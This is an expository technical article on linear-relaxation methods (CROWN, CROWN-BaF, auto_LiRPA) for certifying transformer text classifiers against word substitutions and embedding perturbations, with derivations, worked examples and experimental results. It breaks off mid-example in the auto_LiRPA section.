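# Linear relaxation bounds for verifying and training transformers against text perturbations

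## What it means to certify a text classifier against changed words

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as "positive" or "negative" to a film review. Certifying the classifier on a given text means proving that no change from a precisely defined set would alter the label. For a neural network, an algorithm computes an enclosure containing every output the network could produce on the changed texts, then checks that the correct label has the highest score throughout the enclosure. Linear relaxation-based perturbation analysis (LiRPA) is a family of algorithms that build this enclosure from linear functions. Since 2020, researchers have applied it to transformers, the network design used in today's large language models.

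### Testing and proof

Changing a single word can make an ordinary classifier give the wrong label. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) trained a convolutional network on IMDB film reviews, then searched for harmless-looking rewordings that it misclassified. The network correctly labelled a review containing "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative, but labelled it positive when "found" was changed to "discovered". The network classified 89% of unaltered reviews correctly, but its accuracy fell to 7.9% on 1,000 test reviews in which an attacker could replace words with similar ones.

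The attacker here was a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of 60 altered versions of a review and changes and recombines them for 40 rounds in search of one that the classifier mislabels. Finding such a version proves that the classifier can be fooled on that review, but the search can fail to find one that exists. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal et al., 2018) gives an example from image recognition, in which each pixel of a handwritten eight could change by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attack that followed the network's gradients for 200 steps, with 10 random restarts, ended on an image that the network still classified as an eight. Exhaustive search under the same limit found an image that the network classified as a two.

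A certificate covers the whole set of allowed changes, including those that no attack has tried. The share of test examples that a classifier gets right under every allowed change therefore lies between its verified accuracy and its accuracy under attack. Verified accuracy is the share of examples that the network classifies correctly and for which the method finds a certificate. For the ordinary network of Jia and colleagues, accuracy under attack was 7.9% and verified accuracy was 0.1%. For a second network, also trained on randomly reworded reviews, the figures were 35.2% and 0.3%. The second network might therefore withstand every allowed rewording on about a third of the reviews, or on hardly any.

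Certificates can be quick to compute, at least on a network designed with certification in mind. On one such network, certifying 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while running the genetic attack on the same reviews took over three hours.

### Two perturbation sets

The *perturbation set* defines exactly which changed inputs a proof must cover. Work on text mostly uses two kinds of perturbation set.

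A *synonym substitution set* contains actual word sequences. Each word $w_i$ of the sentence has a fixed list $S(w_i)$ of permitted substitutes, and the set consists of every sentence that picks one option at each position:

$$\{(w_1',\dots,w_n') : w_i' \in S(w_i)\cup\{w_i\}\}.$$

For each word, Jia and colleagues took as candidate substitutes up to eight nearest neighbours within a distance limit, using a vector space built to keep antonyms apart. At test time they also dropped any substitute that made the text much less probable under a language model. Choosing nearest neighbours within a distance limit is still the usual method, as in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) and *S-GBT* (2026). Some researchers also limit how many words may change.

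These sets are far too large to enumerate. A sentence of 20 words with 5 options per word, counting the original, has $5^{20}$ versions, or about 95 trillion. A computer that classified a thousand per second would need roughly 3,000 years to classify them all. The IMDB film reviews are longer, with a median of $10^{31}$ permitted versions per review and a maximum of $10^{271}$.

Giving all synonyms the same vector inside the network would ensure that swapping them changes nothing, but it can also erase distinctions the classifier needs. Jia and colleagues checked what this would do to a vocabulary of 50,000 words. Joining every word to its neighbours, and to their neighbours in turn, put 19,122 words into a single group. That group contained "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible", so a sentiment classifier could not tell these words apart.

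The *embedding ball* is the other kind of perturbation set, and it lives among vectors. A network first turns each word into a list of numbers, the word's *embedding*. In an embedding ball, the vectors of some chosen words may move up to a distance $\epsilon$ from their original places. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, write $P$ for the positions of the chosen words and define

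$$\mathbb{S}_\epsilon=\{(x_1',\dots,x_n') : \|x_i'-x_i\|_p\le\epsilon \text{ for } i\in P,\; x_i'=x_i \text{ for } i\notin P\}.$$

The subscript $p$ specifies how to measure distance. The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the $\ell_1$ norm adds up the changes in all coordinates, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm takes the largest change in any one coordinate. A ball contains infinitely many points, almost none of which is the vector of a word, but a single number, $\epsilon$, sets its size. The largest $\epsilon$ for which a method finds a certificate is the *certified radius*, which can be used to compare methods. A certificate for a ball also covers every substitute whose vector lies inside it, and Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, give this as a reason to study balls. Neither kind of set is meant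 to model how people actually reword sentences.

### The margin, and the cost of an exact answer

A classifier computes a score $y_j$ for each class $j$ and outputs the class with the highest one. Let $c$ be the correct class. The *margin* is the lead of the correct class over its closest rival:

$$m(x') = y_c(x') - \max_{j\neq c} y_j(x').$$

The label stays correct on the whole perturbation set $\mathbb{S}$ exactly when the smallest margin on $\mathbb{S}$ is above zero. Verification therefore means finding $\min_{x'\in\mathbb{S}} m(x')$, or at least showing that it is positive.

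Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all cases in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete for networks whose only nonlinear operation is the ReLU, $\mathrm{ReLU}(y)=\max(y,0)$. A ReLU either passes its input through unchanged or outputs zero. Once we know which of the two happens at every neuron, the network is linear and the problem is easy, but $n$ neurons allow up to $2^n$ combinations. Their solver avoids most of these combinations in practice, and they used it to prove properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. Even so, it can take several hours on a single input to a network of that size, according to Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with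 General Activation Functions*.

Most verifiers therefore compute a provable lower bound $L$ on the true minimum. If $L>0$, the true minimum is also positive, and $L$ is a certificate. If $L\le 0$, the result is inconclusive. Such a method is *sound*, meaning it never certifies an input on which an allowed change alters the prediction. It is also *incomplete*, because it can fail to certify inputs where the prediction is safe. Liu and colleagues call these failures false alarms. Complete methods split the problem into cases until they find a proof or a counterexample, and in the worst case they must check every case.

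Incompleteness affects how to interpret nearly every number in this field, because a certified radius depends on both the network and the verification method. A small radius may mean that the network is fragile or that the bound is loose. Ataei (2026) points out in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* that existing verifiers for attention give no guarantee that would distinguish these cases.

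### Interval bound propagation

The simplest way to get a sound $L$ is *interval bound propagation* (IBP), which passes a lower and an upper number for each neuron through the network, layer by layer. For a linear layer $z = Wx+b$ it is convenient to write the input intervals as midpoints $\mu$ and half-widths $r$. The output intervals then have

$$\mu' = W\mu + b,\qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ is the matrix of absolute values. Take $z = 2x_1-3x_2+1$ with both inputs between 0 and 1. The midpoint is $0.5$, the half-width is $2\cdot 0.5+3\cdot 0.5=2.5$, and $z$ lies between $-2$ and $3$. An increasing function such as the ReLU is easier still, since one applies it to the two endpoints. Gowal and colleagues put the total cost at about two ordinary runs of the network.

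Jia and colleagues applied IBP to text. They enclosed the vectors of each word's options in a box whose limits are the smallest and largest values of each coordinate. They also derived interval rules for multiplication and softmax, two operations that language networks need. The extreme values of a product of two intervals are among the four products of their endpoints. The softmax turns scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$ into positive weights $e^{s_j}/\sum_k e^{s_k}$ that add up to 1, and a weight is largest when its own score is at its upper limit and all the others are at their lower limits.

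IBP's weakness is that it treats neurons as if they could vary independently. Consider

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x),\qquad x\in[-1,1].$$

This function equals $|x|$, with a maximum of 1. Each of the two ReLUs ranges over $[0,1]$, so IBP adds the intervals and gets an upper bound of 2. To reach 2, $x$ would have to be $1$ and $-1$ at the same time. In a deep network, every layer introduces this kind of slack, and it multiplies with depth.

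### Linear relaxation

The remedy is to carry functions of the input through the network where IBP carries bare numbers. A *linear relaxation* replaces a nonlinear operation by one linear function below it and one above it, valid over the range of its inputs. Suppose the input $y$ of a ReLU lies in $[l,u]$ with $l<0<u$. Then

$$a\,y\;\le\;\mathrm{ReLU}(y)\;\le\;\frac{u\,(y-l)}{u-l},\qquad 0\le a\le 1.$$

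The upper line is the chord that joins the two ends of the graph. Below the graph, any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 will do. (If $l\ge 0$ or $u\le 0$ the ReLU is already linear on the range, and no relaxation is necessary.)

On $[-1,1]$ the chord is $0.5y+0.5$. In the example, the first ReLU has $y=x$ and the second has $y=-x$, so

$$f(x)\;\le\;(0.5x+0.5)+(-0.5x+0.5)\;=\;1.$$

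The terms in $x$ cancel, and the bound equals the true maximum. If a classifier's margin were $1.5-f(x)$, IBP would give a lower bound of $-0.5$ and fail to certify the prediction, while the linear bound would give $0.5$ and certify it.

The tightness of the lower bound on $f$ depends on the free slope $a$. With slope 1 for both ReLUs, $f(x)\ge x-x=0$, which is exact. With slope 1 for the first and 0 for the second, $f(x)\ge x$, which is still sound but much looser, since its minimum over the interval is $-1$.

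Zhang and colleagues turned this idea into CROWN, an algorithm for whole networks that became the standard form of LiRPA. It works backward from the output:

1. Write the margin against one rival class as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's neurons, $\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(y_i)+b$.
2. For a lower bound, replace each ReLU by its lower line where $w_i\ge 0$ and by its upper line where $w_i<0$. The result is linear in the $y_i$.
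3. Each $y_i$ is itself a weighted sum of neurons one layer earlier. Substitute that sum, collect the weights, and repeat until only the input is left.

The procedure gives a vector $\mathbf{a}$ and a number $b$ with $m(x)\ge \mathbf{a}^\top x+b$ for every $x$ in the perturbation set. With several rival classes, one computes a bound for each and keeps the smallest. The relaxations in step 2 need a range $[l,u]$ for every neuron, and CROWN gets these ranges by running the same procedure on the earlier layers first. For $m$ layers of $n$ neurons, the running time grows as $m^2n^3$. Zhang and colleagues certified networks of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

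CROWN also sets the lower slope to $a=1$ if $u\ge|l|$ and $a=0$ otherwise, which minimizes the area between the line and the ReLU. This raised certified radii by up to 26% compared with an earlier method that forced the two lines to be parallel. A later variant, α-CROWN, tunes the slopes by gradient descent.

Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) introduced the name LiRPA for all methods that bound a network's output by two linear functions of its input, in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*. They distinguish *backward mode*, which CROWN uses, from *forward mode*, which starts at the input and bounds each neuron in turn by linear functions of the input.

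Either way, the last step is to convert the linear function into a number. Over a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around the original input $x_0$ there is a closed formula:

$$\min_{\|x-x_0\|_p\le\epsilon}\left(\mathbf{a}^\top x+b\right)=\mathbf{a}^\top x_0+b-\epsilon\,\|\mathbf{a}\|_q,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

The norm with index $q$ is the *dual norm*. The formula follows from writing $x=x_0+\delta$ and applying Hölder's inequality, which gives $\mathbf{a}^\top\delta \ge -\|\mathbf{a}\|_q\|\delta\|_p$, with equality for some $\delta$ of length $\epsilon$. The dual of $\ell_2$ is $\ell_2$, while $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ are duals of each other. For $\mathbf{a}=(3,-4)$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the subtracted term $\epsilon\|\mathbf{a}\|_q$ is $0.5$ for an $\ell_2$ ball, $0.7$ for an $\ell_\infty$ ball and $0.4$ for an $\ell_1$ ball. When several words can be perturbed at once, each within its own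 ball, the bound subtracts $\epsilon\|\mathbf{a}_k\|_q$ for each of them, where $\mathbf{a}_k$ is the part of $\mathbf{a}$ that multiplies that word's vector.

We can't solve this formula directly for the largest $\epsilon$ that leaves the bound positive, because the ranges $[l,u]$, and with them $\mathbf{a}$ and $b$, also depend on $\epsilon$. Zhang and colleagues instead run a binary search, increasing the radius if the certificate succeeds and decreasing it if it fails.

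### What a transformer encoder computes

The 2018 version of CROWN handles networks that alternate between linear layers and functions of one variable, but transformers also include other operations. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for translation, with an encoder that processes the input text and a decoder that generates the output text. Text classification needs only the encoder.

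The encoder adds a fixed position vector to each word embedding and sends the results through a stack of identical layers. Let $z_i$ be a layer's input vector at position $i$. Three learned matrices turn it into a *query* $q_i$, a *key* $k_i$ and a *value* $v_i$. The *attention score* $s_{ij}=q_i^\top k_j/\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors, determines how heavily position $i$ weights position $j$. A softmax converts the scores of position $i$ into weights $a_{ij}$, and the output at that position is the weighted sum $\sum_j a_{ij}v_j$. Several such units, called heads, run in parallel with their own matrices, and another linear map combines their outputs.

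A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. The attention part and the feed-forward part each have a *residual connection*, which adds the part's input to its output. *Layer normalisation* then subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. After the last layer, a pooling step combines all positions into one vector, from which the model computes the class scores.

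For verification it matters how each operation treats quantities that the perturbation can move.

| Operation | Formula | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys, values | $W_Q z_i,\; W_K z_i,\; W_V z_i$ | linear |
| Attention scores | $q_i^\top k_j/\sqrt{d_k}$ | product of two perturbed quantities |
| Softmax, exponential | $e^{s_{ij}}$ | one variable |
| Softmax, division | $e^{s_{ij}}\cdot\left(1/\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}\right)$ | product of two perturbed quantities |
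| Weighted sum | $\sum_j a_{ij}v_j$ | product of two perturbed quantities |
| Feed-forward layer | $W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1z+b_1)+b_2$ | linear, with a one-variable ReLU between |
| Residual connection | input + output | linear |
| Layer normalisation, centring | $z-\mathrm{mean}(z)$ | linear |
| Layer normalisation, scaling | centred vector ÷ standard deviation | product of two perturbed quantities |

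Linear operations don't loosen a linear bound. For functions of one variable, such as the exponential, a chord bounds the curve from above and a tangent from below. Division can be treated as a reciprocal, which is also a function of one variable, followed by a product. Shi and colleagues trained transformers without the scaling step of layer normalisation, which tightened their bounds and left accuracy about the same.

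The remaining operations to bound are the products in attention. In the transformer of Vaswani and colleagues, each layer has 8 heads, with queries, keys and values of 64 coordinates. For a sentence of 20 words, one head computes $20\cdot20\cdot64=25{,}600$ products for its scores and as many for its weighted sums, so a layer has about 410,000. If a single word changes, only that word's query, key and value change in the first layer, but the weighted sums carry the change to every position. From the second layer on, both factors of practically every product can vary. The lines that CROWN uses to bound a curve from above and below do not apply to a product $xy$, because its graph over a rectangle of inputs is a saddle, so a verifier for transformers has to find planes above and below it.

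## The first linear-relaxation verifier for transformers

Shi and colleagues derived such planes for what they describe as the first verification algorithm for transformers, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2020. The algorithm extends CROWN, and later papers call it CROWN-BaF, for "backward and forward", because it propagates linear bounds in both directions.

Two properties of attention made it hard to apply earlier verifiers to transformers. *Cross-nonlinearity* is the multiplication of quantities that both vary with the input, such as a query and a key, and it makes bounds loose. *Cross-position dependency* is the spread of a change in one word to every position of the sentence, and its main effect is to increase the computation the bounds require. CROWN-BaF handles each property with a separate technique.

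### Planes above and below a product

Suppose $x$ lies in $[l_x,u_x]$ and $y$ lies in $[l_y,u_y]$. Shi and colleagues bound the product by

$$l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y\;\le\; xy\;\le\; u_y x + l_x y - l_x u_y.$$

Both inequalities come from multiplying two nonnegative quantities. Expanding $(x-l_x)(y-l_y)\ge 0$ gives the lower plane, which is the left-hand inequality, and expanding $(x-l_x)(u_y-y)\ge 0$ gives the upper plane. The bounds also hold for negative ranges, since neither step depends on the signs of $x$ and $y$.

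With $x$ in $[1,3]$ and $y$ in $[2,4]$, the lower plane is $2x+y-2$ and the upper plane is $4x+y-4$. The planes have the following heights at the centre and corners of the rectangle.

| $(x,y)$ | Lower plane | True product | Upper plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| (1, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| (3, 2) | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| (3, 4) | 8 | 12 | 12 |

Each plane touches the surface along two adjacent edges of the rectangle and is furthest from it at the opposite corner, where the gap equals the product of the two widths, here $2\cdot 2=4$.

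No other plane gives a tighter bound on average. A plane's average height over a rectangle equals its height at the centre, which is also the mean of its heights at either pair of opposite corners. Any plane below the surface has height at most 4 at $(1,4)$ and 6 at $(3,2)$, so its height at the centre is at most 5, which the lower plane attains. By the same argument with the other two corners, any plane above the surface has height at least 7 at the centre.

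If the two factors vary independently, the planes offer no advantage over intervals. Over the whole rectangle, the lower plane has a minimum of 2 and the upper plane has a maximum of 12, which are also the limits that interval multiplication gives. The advantage appears when both factors depend on the same input, as queries and keys do. Let $x=2+t$ and $y=3-t$, with $t$ between $-1$ and $1$. Substituting these into the planes gives

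$$5+t\;\le\; xy\;\le\; 7+3t,$$

so the product lies between 4 and 10. The true range is 4 to 6.25, and intervals still give 2 to 12.

The upper limit of 10 is so loose because $t=1$ is the corner $(3,2)$, where the upper plane is worst. A mirror-image plane, which touches the other two edges, has the same average gap and would give an upper limit of 8 in this example. CROWN-BaF always uses the same pair of planes, a strategy that Liu and colleagues call rigid. Later verifiers choose between the two pairs or mix them.

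The largest gap is the product of two widths. For a small embedding ball, the widths of the queries and keys are roughly proportional to $\epsilon$, so the gap is roughly proportional to $\epsilon^2$. The relaxation is therefore nearly exact for tiny balls and gets worse quickly as the ball grows. It also gets worse in later layers, where the ranges have already widened.

### Following the bounds through attention

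Let $x$ now stand for the vectors of all the perturbed words, joined into one long vector. For every quantity $z$ inside an attention head, CROWN-BaF computes a pair of linear functions of $x$ that enclose it:

$$\underline{a}^\top x+\underline{b}\;\le\; z\;\le\;\overline{a}^\top x+\overline{b}.$$

Words outside the perturbed set keep their original vectors, so their contribution goes into the constants $\underline{b}$ and $\overline{b}$. The method carries these pairs forward through the head, one operation at a time:

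1. **Queries, keys and values.** These are weighted sums of the layer's inputs. For an upper bound, the method uses an input's upper function where its weight is positive and its lower function where the weight is negative. In the first layer both functions coincide, because queries, keys and values are exactly linear in the word vectors.
2. **Scores.** The score $s_{ij}$ is a sum of products $q_{ih}k_{jh}$ over the coordinates $h$, divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$. The method replaces each product by its two planes and adds them up. It then substitutes the linear functions for $q_{ih}$ and $k_{jh}$, again choosing upper or lower functions by the sign of each coefficient.
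3. **Exponentials.** The dual-norm formula turns the bounds on a score into a numerical range $[l,u]$. Over that range, the method bounds $e^{s}$ by a chord and a tangent.
4. **The sum.** Adding the bounds on the exponentials gives bounds on the denominator of the softmax.
5. **The reciprocal.** On positive numbers $1/S$ is also convex, so a chord and a tangent work again. The function decreases, so its upper bound uses the lower bound on the sum.
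6. **Attention weights.** Each weight is the product of an exponential and the reciprocal, and the planes for products apply.
7. **The output.** The planes apply once more to the products $a_{ij}v_j$ of weights and values, and adding over $j$ gives the output of the head.

The third step takes a reciprocal, which has no finite bound over a range that includes zero, so the lower bounds on the exponentials must stay positive. The tangent to $e^s$ at $s=d$ falls to zero at $s=d-1$, so $d$ must be less than $l+1$, where $l$ is the lower limit of $s$, even if a larger $d$ would bring the tangent closer to the curve on average.

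A small case shows what this chain of steps keeps and what it loses. Suppose a position has two scores, $s_1=t$ and $s_2=-t$, where $t$ is an input between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, and suppose the values are fixed numbers, 3 and 2. The exact output is then between 2.27 and 2.73. With tangents at zero, the exponentials satisfy

$$1+t\le e^{t}\le 1.128+1.042\,t,\qquad 1-t\le e^{-t}\le 1.128-1.042\,t.$$

In the sum, the terms in $t$ cancel, and the denominator lies between 2 and 2.255, which is its exact range. Separate intervals for the two exponentials would have given 1.21 to 3.30. The reciprocal then lies between 0.442 and 0.5, and the planes for the first weight give

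$$0.442\,(1+t)\;\le\; a_1\;\le\; 0.564+0.521\,t.$$

The bounds on $a_2$ are the same with $-t$ in place of $t$. Multiplying the bounds by the values and adding the results puts the output between $0.442\,(5+t)$ and $2.819+0.521\,t$. Over the full range of $t$, the output therefore lies between 1.99 and 3.08.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes the exact range of each weight, 0.27 to 0.73, while the linear bounds give a looser range of 0.22 to 0.82. But IBP then adds up the extremes as though both weights could be large at once, which gives an output range of 1.34 to 3.66. The linear bounds give a tighter output range because they capture how one weight falls when the other rises.

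Attention weights always add up to 1, but the bounds in this example allow a total between 0.88 and 1.13. *GaLileo* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) argues that the main source of imprecision in CROWN-BaF is that it relaxes each exponential and the reciprocal in the softmax separately. This ignores how the inputs of the softmax depend on one another, and the resulting error accumulates from layer to layer. Later verifiers bound the softmax as a single function, which they could do without replacing the rest of the procedure. For example, *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) tightens the softmax bounds and uses existing methods, including that of Shi and colleagues, for the products in attention.

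### Forward inside attention, backward elsewhere

The steps above run in forward mode, but CROWN's backward mode usually gives tighter bounds. Consider a network that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(y)$ and later subtracts it from itself. Backward mode combines the coefficients first, giving $1-1=0$, so it bounds the result at exactly zero without relaxing the ReLU. Forward mode has already replaced the ReLU with an upper and a lower line, so it computes the upper bound by subtracting the lower line from the upper one. This gives an upper bound of 1 for $y$ in $[-1,1]$ if the lower line has slope 0 or 1. Real networks seldom cancel a neuron completely, but they often use the same neuron with weights of opposite sign.

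Backward mode requires a lot of computation on a transformer because of cross-position dependency. Consider a network of $m$ sub-layers, each a single step such as a linear map, a ReLU or an attention operation, that processes a sentence of $n$ positions. To find the ranges in one sub-layer, backward mode expresses that sub-layer's neurons in terms of every earlier sub-layer, so covering all $m$ sub-layers involves about $m^2/2$ pairs. Each pair needs a coefficient matrix from every position in the later sub-layer to every position in the earlier one, because attention connects them all. This gives $n^2$ matrices per pair and $O(m^2n^2)$ in total.

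Forward mode avoids this by expressing each neuron directly in terms of the perturbed words. It needs $O(mn)$ matrices, one per position and sub-layer. The matrices get wider as more words are perturbed, so the saving depends on perturbing few words at a time.

Shi and colleagues combine forward and backward propagation. They propagate bounds forward inside attention, as in the seven steps, and backward through all other sub-layers, which treat each position separately. To bound a neuron in a feed-forward layer, for example, they trace it back to the nearest attention output. They already have linear bounds on that output in terms of the perturbed word vectors, so they substitute these directly and skip all the earlier sub-layers.

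The backward part never crosses an attention operation, so it only computes matrices from a position to itself. This reduces their number from $O(m^2n^2)$ to $O(m^2n)$, a saving that grows with sentence length. The forward part adds $O(mn)$ matrices, which does not change the order of growth. For example, 12 sub-layers form 66 pairs, so with 20 positions a fully backward method would compute 26,400 matrices. The combined method would compute at most 1,320, plus 240 for the forward part.

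Measured running times confirm the saving, though it is smaller than the count of matrices suggests. Shi and colleagues compared three versions of the algorithm on models with hidden layers a quarter of the usual size, because the fully backward version required too much computation on larger ones. The combined version took about 26 seconds, the fully backward version about 140 seconds, and the fully forward version about 12 seconds. The combined and fully backward versions certified similar radii, while the fully forward version certified much smaller ones. Forward mode therefore loosens the bounds mostly outside attention, in layers where a backward pass requires little computation. The comparison covers only small models with one perturbed word, and does not establish that the combined and fully backward versions would certify similar radii in a deep network.

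### Certified radii on restaurant and film reviews

The main experiments used two datasets for classifying opinions as positive or negative. Yelp contains reviews of restaurants and other businesses, with 560,000 training examples and 38,000 test examples. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) contains sentences and phrases from film reviews. Shi and colleagues trained one-, two- and three-layer transformers from scratch on each dataset. Networks this small can still learn the task. Liu and colleagues later trained similar models with one to six layers, which correctly classified about 91% of Yelp examples and 82% to 83% of SST examples.

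The test for each setting used 10 randomly chosen, correctly classified examples of at most 32 tokens. The verifier perturbed each position separately and searched for the largest $\epsilon$ it could certify. This gave an average radius and a smallest radius for each sentence.

The experiments included $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ balls. For the same $\epsilon$, the $\ell_1$ ball lies inside the $\ell_2$ ball, which lies inside the $\ell_\infty$ ball. A certificate for a larger ball therefore also covers the smaller ones, and the true safe radius is largest in $\ell_1$. The average radii for $\ell_2$ balls on Yelp were as follows.

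| Layers | IBP | CROWN-BaF | CROWN-BaF ÷ IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.1\times10^{-4}$ | 0.483 | about 1,600 |
| 2 | $2.2\times10^{-7}$ | 0.149 | about 680,000 |
| 3 | $7.1\times10^{-10}$ | 0.072 | about 100 million |

A radius is meaningful only relative to the scale of the embeddings. Multiplying all word vectors by ten, and dividing the next layer's weights by ten to compensate, would leave the classifier's behaviour unchanged but make every radius ten times larger. Shi and colleagues therefore tried every word in the vocabulary at each position and measured the distance to the closest one that changed the predicted label. No sound method can certify a ball that contains such a word, so this distance is an upper limit on the true safe radius. On Yelp, it averaged about 1.0 to 1.1 for all three depths.

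IBP's radii are too small to be useful compared with that limit. Part of the reason is that IBP bounds each coordinate separately, which replaces the $\ell_2$ ball with a box whose corners, in 256 dimensions, are $16\epsilon$ from the center. But that factor is the same at every depth, so it can't explain why adding a second layer divides IBP's radius by about 1,400 and adding a third divides it by a further 310. Those drops happen because the looseness in IBP's bounds multiplies from layer to layer.

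For a one-layer model, CROWN-BaF certifies a radius a little less than half the distance to the nearest harmful word. The fraction falls to about a seventh with two layers and about a fifteenth with three. The true radius lies between the certified radius and that distance, which was found by enumeration. Enumeration cannot narrow this range further because it tries only word vectors, and a closer harmful point may lie between them.

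The decline from 0.483 to 0.072 could mean that deeper models are more fragile, that the bounds are looser on them, or both. The structure of attention suggests that the bounds would be looser. With one perturbed word in a sentence of 20, the first layer has 400 scores per head, and only the score of the perturbed word with itself multiplies two varying quantities. The other 399 scores have at least one fixed factor, so the planes are exact. Most of the nonlinearity in that layer comes from the softmax and from the products of attention weights with the perturbed word's value. In later layers, almost every score multiplies two varying quantities.

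Later verifiers give more direct evidence, because a sound method that certifies a larger radius on the same network proves that the earlier bound was loose. In 2026, Liu and colleagues changed only the planes for products in CROWN-BaF, their baseline. On SST this made little difference with one layer, but with six layers it raised some certified radii to up to 3.6 times the baseline. *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* reported the largest improvement, with average radii 28 times larger than the previous state of the art, using a different way of enclosing the network's values. A substantial part of the decline with depth therefore comes from the verifier, though how much comes from the networks themselves is unknown.

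Shi and colleagues also perturbed two words at once, each within its own $\ell_2$ ball. The certified radii were smaller than for one word, as expected for a larger perturbation set, but still exceeded IBP's by orders of magnitude. They had no upper limit to compare with for pairs of words because there were too many replacements to check. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 100 million replacements for each pair of positions, and a 20-word sentence has 190 pairs. *GaLileo* later certified balls around three or more words.

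Ten examples per setting are enough to show that CROWN-BaF beats IBP, because the difference is at least three orders of magnitude, but too few to estimate how radii vary across ordinary reviews or to detect a modest difference between two good verifiers. By comparison, Liu and colleagues used 140 verification tasks for each model. The restriction to short texts also matters, because many reviews are longer than 32 tokens and a perturbation can spread to more positions in a longer input.

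The networks were also easier to verify than standard transformers because they had at most three layers and their layer normalisation had no scaling step. The certificates apply only to these modified networks, not to a standard transformer trained on the same reviews. Shi and colleagues left out BERT, a widely used pretrained encoder, because existing methods could not verify it tightly.

### Radii as a measure of word importance

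A classifier should be more sensitive to changes in the words its decision depends on. If certified radii follow the network's actual sensitivity, the most important word in a sentence should have the smallest radius. If they mostly reflect slack in the bounds, the ranking of words by radius could be close to arbitrary. Shi and colleagues tested this on one-layer models with $\ell_2$ balls around one word at a time.

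SST allowed a quantitative test because human annotators had rated its individual words from 0 (very negative) to 4 (very positive), with 2 as neutral. A word's importance score was the distance of its rating from 2, so "terrible" would score high and "the" near zero. For 100 random test sentences, the researchers picked the words with the smallest and largest certified radii and averaged their importance scores. They repeated this with words ranked by the size of the gradient at the word's vector, and again with words ranked by the distance to the nearest word that changed the label.

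The certified radii separated the words best of the three methods, with the highest average score for the words ranked most important and the lowest for those ranked least important. On Yelp, which has no ratings for single words, Shi and colleagues inspected 10 examples by hand. Most of the words with the smallest radii expressed an opinion, while those with the largest radii were mainly function words.

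This supports using the radii to compare words within a sentence, even when their absolute size is too small. A certified radius accounts for the network's behaviour throughout a ball around the original point, whereas a gradient describes the network only at that point, and the distance to another word depends on which words are nearby in the vocabulary. However, the evidence is limited to one-layer models, where the bounds are tightest. The human ratings also apply to words out of context, and a word such as "but" may be neutral on its own yet decide the meaning of a review.

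## Bounding all synonym combinations at once with auto_LiRPA

CROWN-BaF's formulas fit one kind of transformer, so a different network design needs new derivations and new code. It also certifies balls around only one or two words, while an attacker can replace words throughout a review. Xu and colleagues addressed both limits in a NeurIPS 2020 paper. Their software library, auto_LiRPA, derives linear bounds for a network from its program code and can minimise them over every permitted combination of synonyms.

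### A bounding rule for each operation

Researchers had previously written separate LiRPA programs for residual image networks, graph networks, recurrent networks and transformers. Xu and colleagues compare this to deriving each new network's gradients by hand, as researchers did before automatic differentiation. A library such as PyTorch represents a network as a *computational graph*, with a node for each operation and an arrow from each node to the nodes that use its output. The library has a derivative rule for each type of operation and combines these rules along the arrows. auto_LiRPA works the same way, but with a bounding rule for each type of operation.

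In backward mode, the lower bound contains terms of the form $A\,h$, where $h$ is a node's output and $A$ is its coefficient. A rule replaces such a term with a linear expression in the node's inputs that is never larger than $A\,h$. Three types of rule cover most networks.

| Operation | Replacement for $A\,h$ |
|---|---|
| Linear map, $h=Wz+b$ | $AWz+Ab$, which is exact |
| Function of one variable, $h=\sigma(z)$ | $A$ times the lower line if $A\ge 0$, or times the upper line if $A<0$ |
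| Function of two variables, such as $h=z_1z_2$ | $A$ times the lower plane if $A\ge 0$, or times the upper plane if $A<0$ |

For products, auto_LiRPA uses the planes that Shi and colleagues derived by hand for attention. Together, the rules for products and linear maps cover the matrix multiplications in attention.

At every stage, the algorithm holds a bound of the form

$$m(x)\;\ge\;\sum_i A_i\,h_i(x)+d,$$

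where the sum runs over the nodes of the graph. At the start, the output node has coefficient 1 and all others have 0, so both sides equal the margin. Each rule replaces one term with something no larger, so the inequality remains true. The algorithm stops when only input nodes have nonzero coefficients, which leaves a linear function of the word vectors.

### Adding up coefficients at a residual connection

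A node's output often goes to several other nodes. The input of a transformer layer, for instance, goes to the queries, keys, values and residual connection. auto_LiRPA therefore counts how many of each node's successors it still has to process, and applies the node's rule only when this count reaches zero. By then, it has added up the coefficients from all the successors, just as backpropagation adds up gradients over several paths.

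For a small example, take a number $x$ between $-2$ and $1$ and compute

$$h=\mathrm{ReLU}(x),\qquad u=h-0.5,\qquad p=\mathrm{ReLU}(u),\qquad y=h-p.$$

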